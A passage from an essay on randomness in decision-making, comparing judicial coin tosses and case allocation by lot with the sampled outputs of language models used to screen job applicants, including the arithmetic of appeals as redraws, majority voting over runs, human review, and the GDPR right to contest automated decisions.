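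Random assignment also stops litigants and officials from choosing a sympathetic judge. This is a good reason to assign cases by lot, but it isn't a reason to reject coin tosses, since a fair coin doesn't favor either side. A coin toss also doesn't always risk a wrong answer. If 20 and 30 days were both proper sentences, Friess's coin could not have produced an improper one.

The better objection is that once the coin is tossed, no evidence or argument from the parties can affect the result, and the loser has no reasoning to attack on appeal. A randomly assigned judge still has to listen to the parties and defend a conclusion. A coin toss also makes it impossible to tell whether the judge found the case evenly balanced or didn't do the work. These are good reasons to reject most uses of a coin toss to decide the merits of a case, but they are weak where a judge has heard both sides, explained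 why two results are equally proper, and then chosen between them at random.

A language model that reasons before it answers is somewhat like the lottery that assigns cases to judges. An early draw can commit the model to one line of argument, much as the draw of a judge does, and the reasoning that follows responds to the applicant's file. But a judge has to answer for a ruling and can be held to it in the next case, whereas the next run of the model may argue the opposite. The model's reasoning may also have had little influence on its answer. The system that gives only a one-word answer is closer to a weighted coin. The application affects the weights, but the applicant has no reasoning to appeal against.

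### Is an arbitrary refusal a wrong?

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that arbitrariness is mainly wrong when many institutions use the same algorithm, or algorithms built from the same data, so that one arbitrary judgement excludes a person from a wide range of opportunities. Discrimination aside, they think arbitrariness in a single decision usually isn't a serious moral wrong. An employer who rejects someone for a silly reason may be foolish, but the applicant can go elsewhere.

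This view makes random refusals less troubling than fixed ones, but only if the draws are separate. Suppose ten employers buy the same screening service, which refuses a particular applicant 54 per cent of the time. If each employer runs the application afresh, all ten will refuse about 0.2 per cent of the time. If the service runs it once and sends everyone the same answer, all ten will refuse 54 per cent of the time. The applicant gets 4.6 interviews on average in both cases. An auditor who examines only one employer would miss this difference, so the auditor should ask the service whether it reuses its answers.

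Creel and Hellman's argument is less reassuring when the person has no other decision-maker to turn to. A tax authority or an asylum court has no competitors, so a single arbitrary refusal excludes the person completely. Even when there are alternatives, an applicant who wanted this particular job may have little interest in the other nine jobs.

Jain, Creel and Wilson go further and argue for allocating some scarce goods partly by lottery. Some research funders already do this. The British Academy, for example, has drawn lots for small grants among applications that its reviewers judged good enough. Suppose an employer has ten interviews to offer and 30 applicants. Six are clearly the strongest, 14 don't meet the requirements, and the employer can't rank the other ten. In a *partial lottery*, the six get interviews and the ten draw lots for the remaining four places, with a 40 per cent chance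 each. Unlike a sampled answer, this draw can't reject any of the six strongest applicants or select any of the 14 who don't meet the requirements.

The traditional reply is that like cases should be treated alike. If two applicants have identical files and each has a 46 per cent chance, separate draws will give them different results about half the time (2 × 0.46 × 0.54). A defender of lotteries can answer that they were treated alike because both had the same chance. That answer is convincing when two people want one place, because the only way to give them equal results is to leave the place empty. Without that scarcity, the draw creates an unnecessary inequality.

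Equal results are not enough either. If two applicants both deserve an interview, using the same random number for both gives them the same result, but they could still both be rejected.

The law gives this claim limited support. Discrimination law mainly forbids treating people worse because of traits such as sex or ethnicity, and an unrigged draw with equal odds doesn't do that. Public bodies applying EU law have a broader duty not to treat comparable situations differently without an objective justification. A real shortage of places might be such a justification, but no court has decided whether a language model's ordinary sampling could be one.

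### When an appeal is another draw

Suppose the employer allows appeals, and an appeal is simply another run. The applicant gets a yes at once with probability 0.46. Otherwise, the appeal succeeds with the same probability, so the total chance is

0.46 + 0.54 × 0.46 = 0.71

Nothing about the application has changed. Someone with an identical file who accepts the first refusal gets only one run, with a 46 per cent chance, so the appeal favours people who have the time and confidence to complain. With up to five runs, the chance is 95 per cent. To allow one appeal and keep the total at 46 per cent, the employer would have to lower the chance on each run to about 27 per cent, which is all that a person who doesn't appeal would get.

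A second draw is the right remedy if the first was invalid, for instance because a manager had secretly rerun the application. The new draw replaces the old one and gives the applicant the 46 per cent chance they should have had. A new draw doesn't help with complaints about the odds or the reasons.

The employer might instead run the application many times and take the majority answer. The table compares this with an appeal that draws again.

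| Chance of yes on one run | Chance with one appeal by second run | Chance if the majority of 101 runs decides |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51% | almost 0% |
| 46% | 71% | 21% |
| 54% | 79% | 79% |
| 70% | 91% | almost 100% |

A majority vote reduces the influence of chance and gives no advantage to persistence. But it turns small differences in the odds into large differences in results. Suppose two equally qualified applicants have chances of 52 and 48 per cent only because their names affect the model's output. With one run each, the gap is four percentage points. If the majority of 1,001 runs decides, their chances are about 90 and 10 per cent. A majority vote is therefore safe only after a distribution audit has found that the system favours the right outcome for the right reasons. More runs can't help an applicant who complains that the system undervalues people like them.

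A human reviewer can consider that complaint. Suppose the system gives qualified and unqualified applicants the same 46 per cent chance of approval, and the reviewer approves 90 per cent of the qualified applicants who appeal and 10 per cent of the unqualified ones. With an appeal to the reviewer, a qualified applicant's total chance is 95 per cent and an unqualified applicant's is 51 per cent. If the appeal were a second run of the system instead, both would have a 71 per cent chance. Reviewers are inconsistent too, so the employer should measure their approval rates rather than assume them.

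EU law also favours review by a person over another run. When an employer relies on a contract or consent to justify an automated decision, Article 22 of the GDPR gives the applicant the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision, none of which another run provides. European data protection authorities expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result, so a recruiter who only confirms that the software rejected the applicant wouldn't be enough.

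Review after a complaint still misses unqualified applicants who got a yes by chance, because they have no reason to appeal. That is why the unqualified applicant in the example still has a 51 per cent chance despite a fairly accurate reviewer. An employer can avoid much of this by running each application through the system several times and sending those with mixed answers to a person before telling anyone the result.
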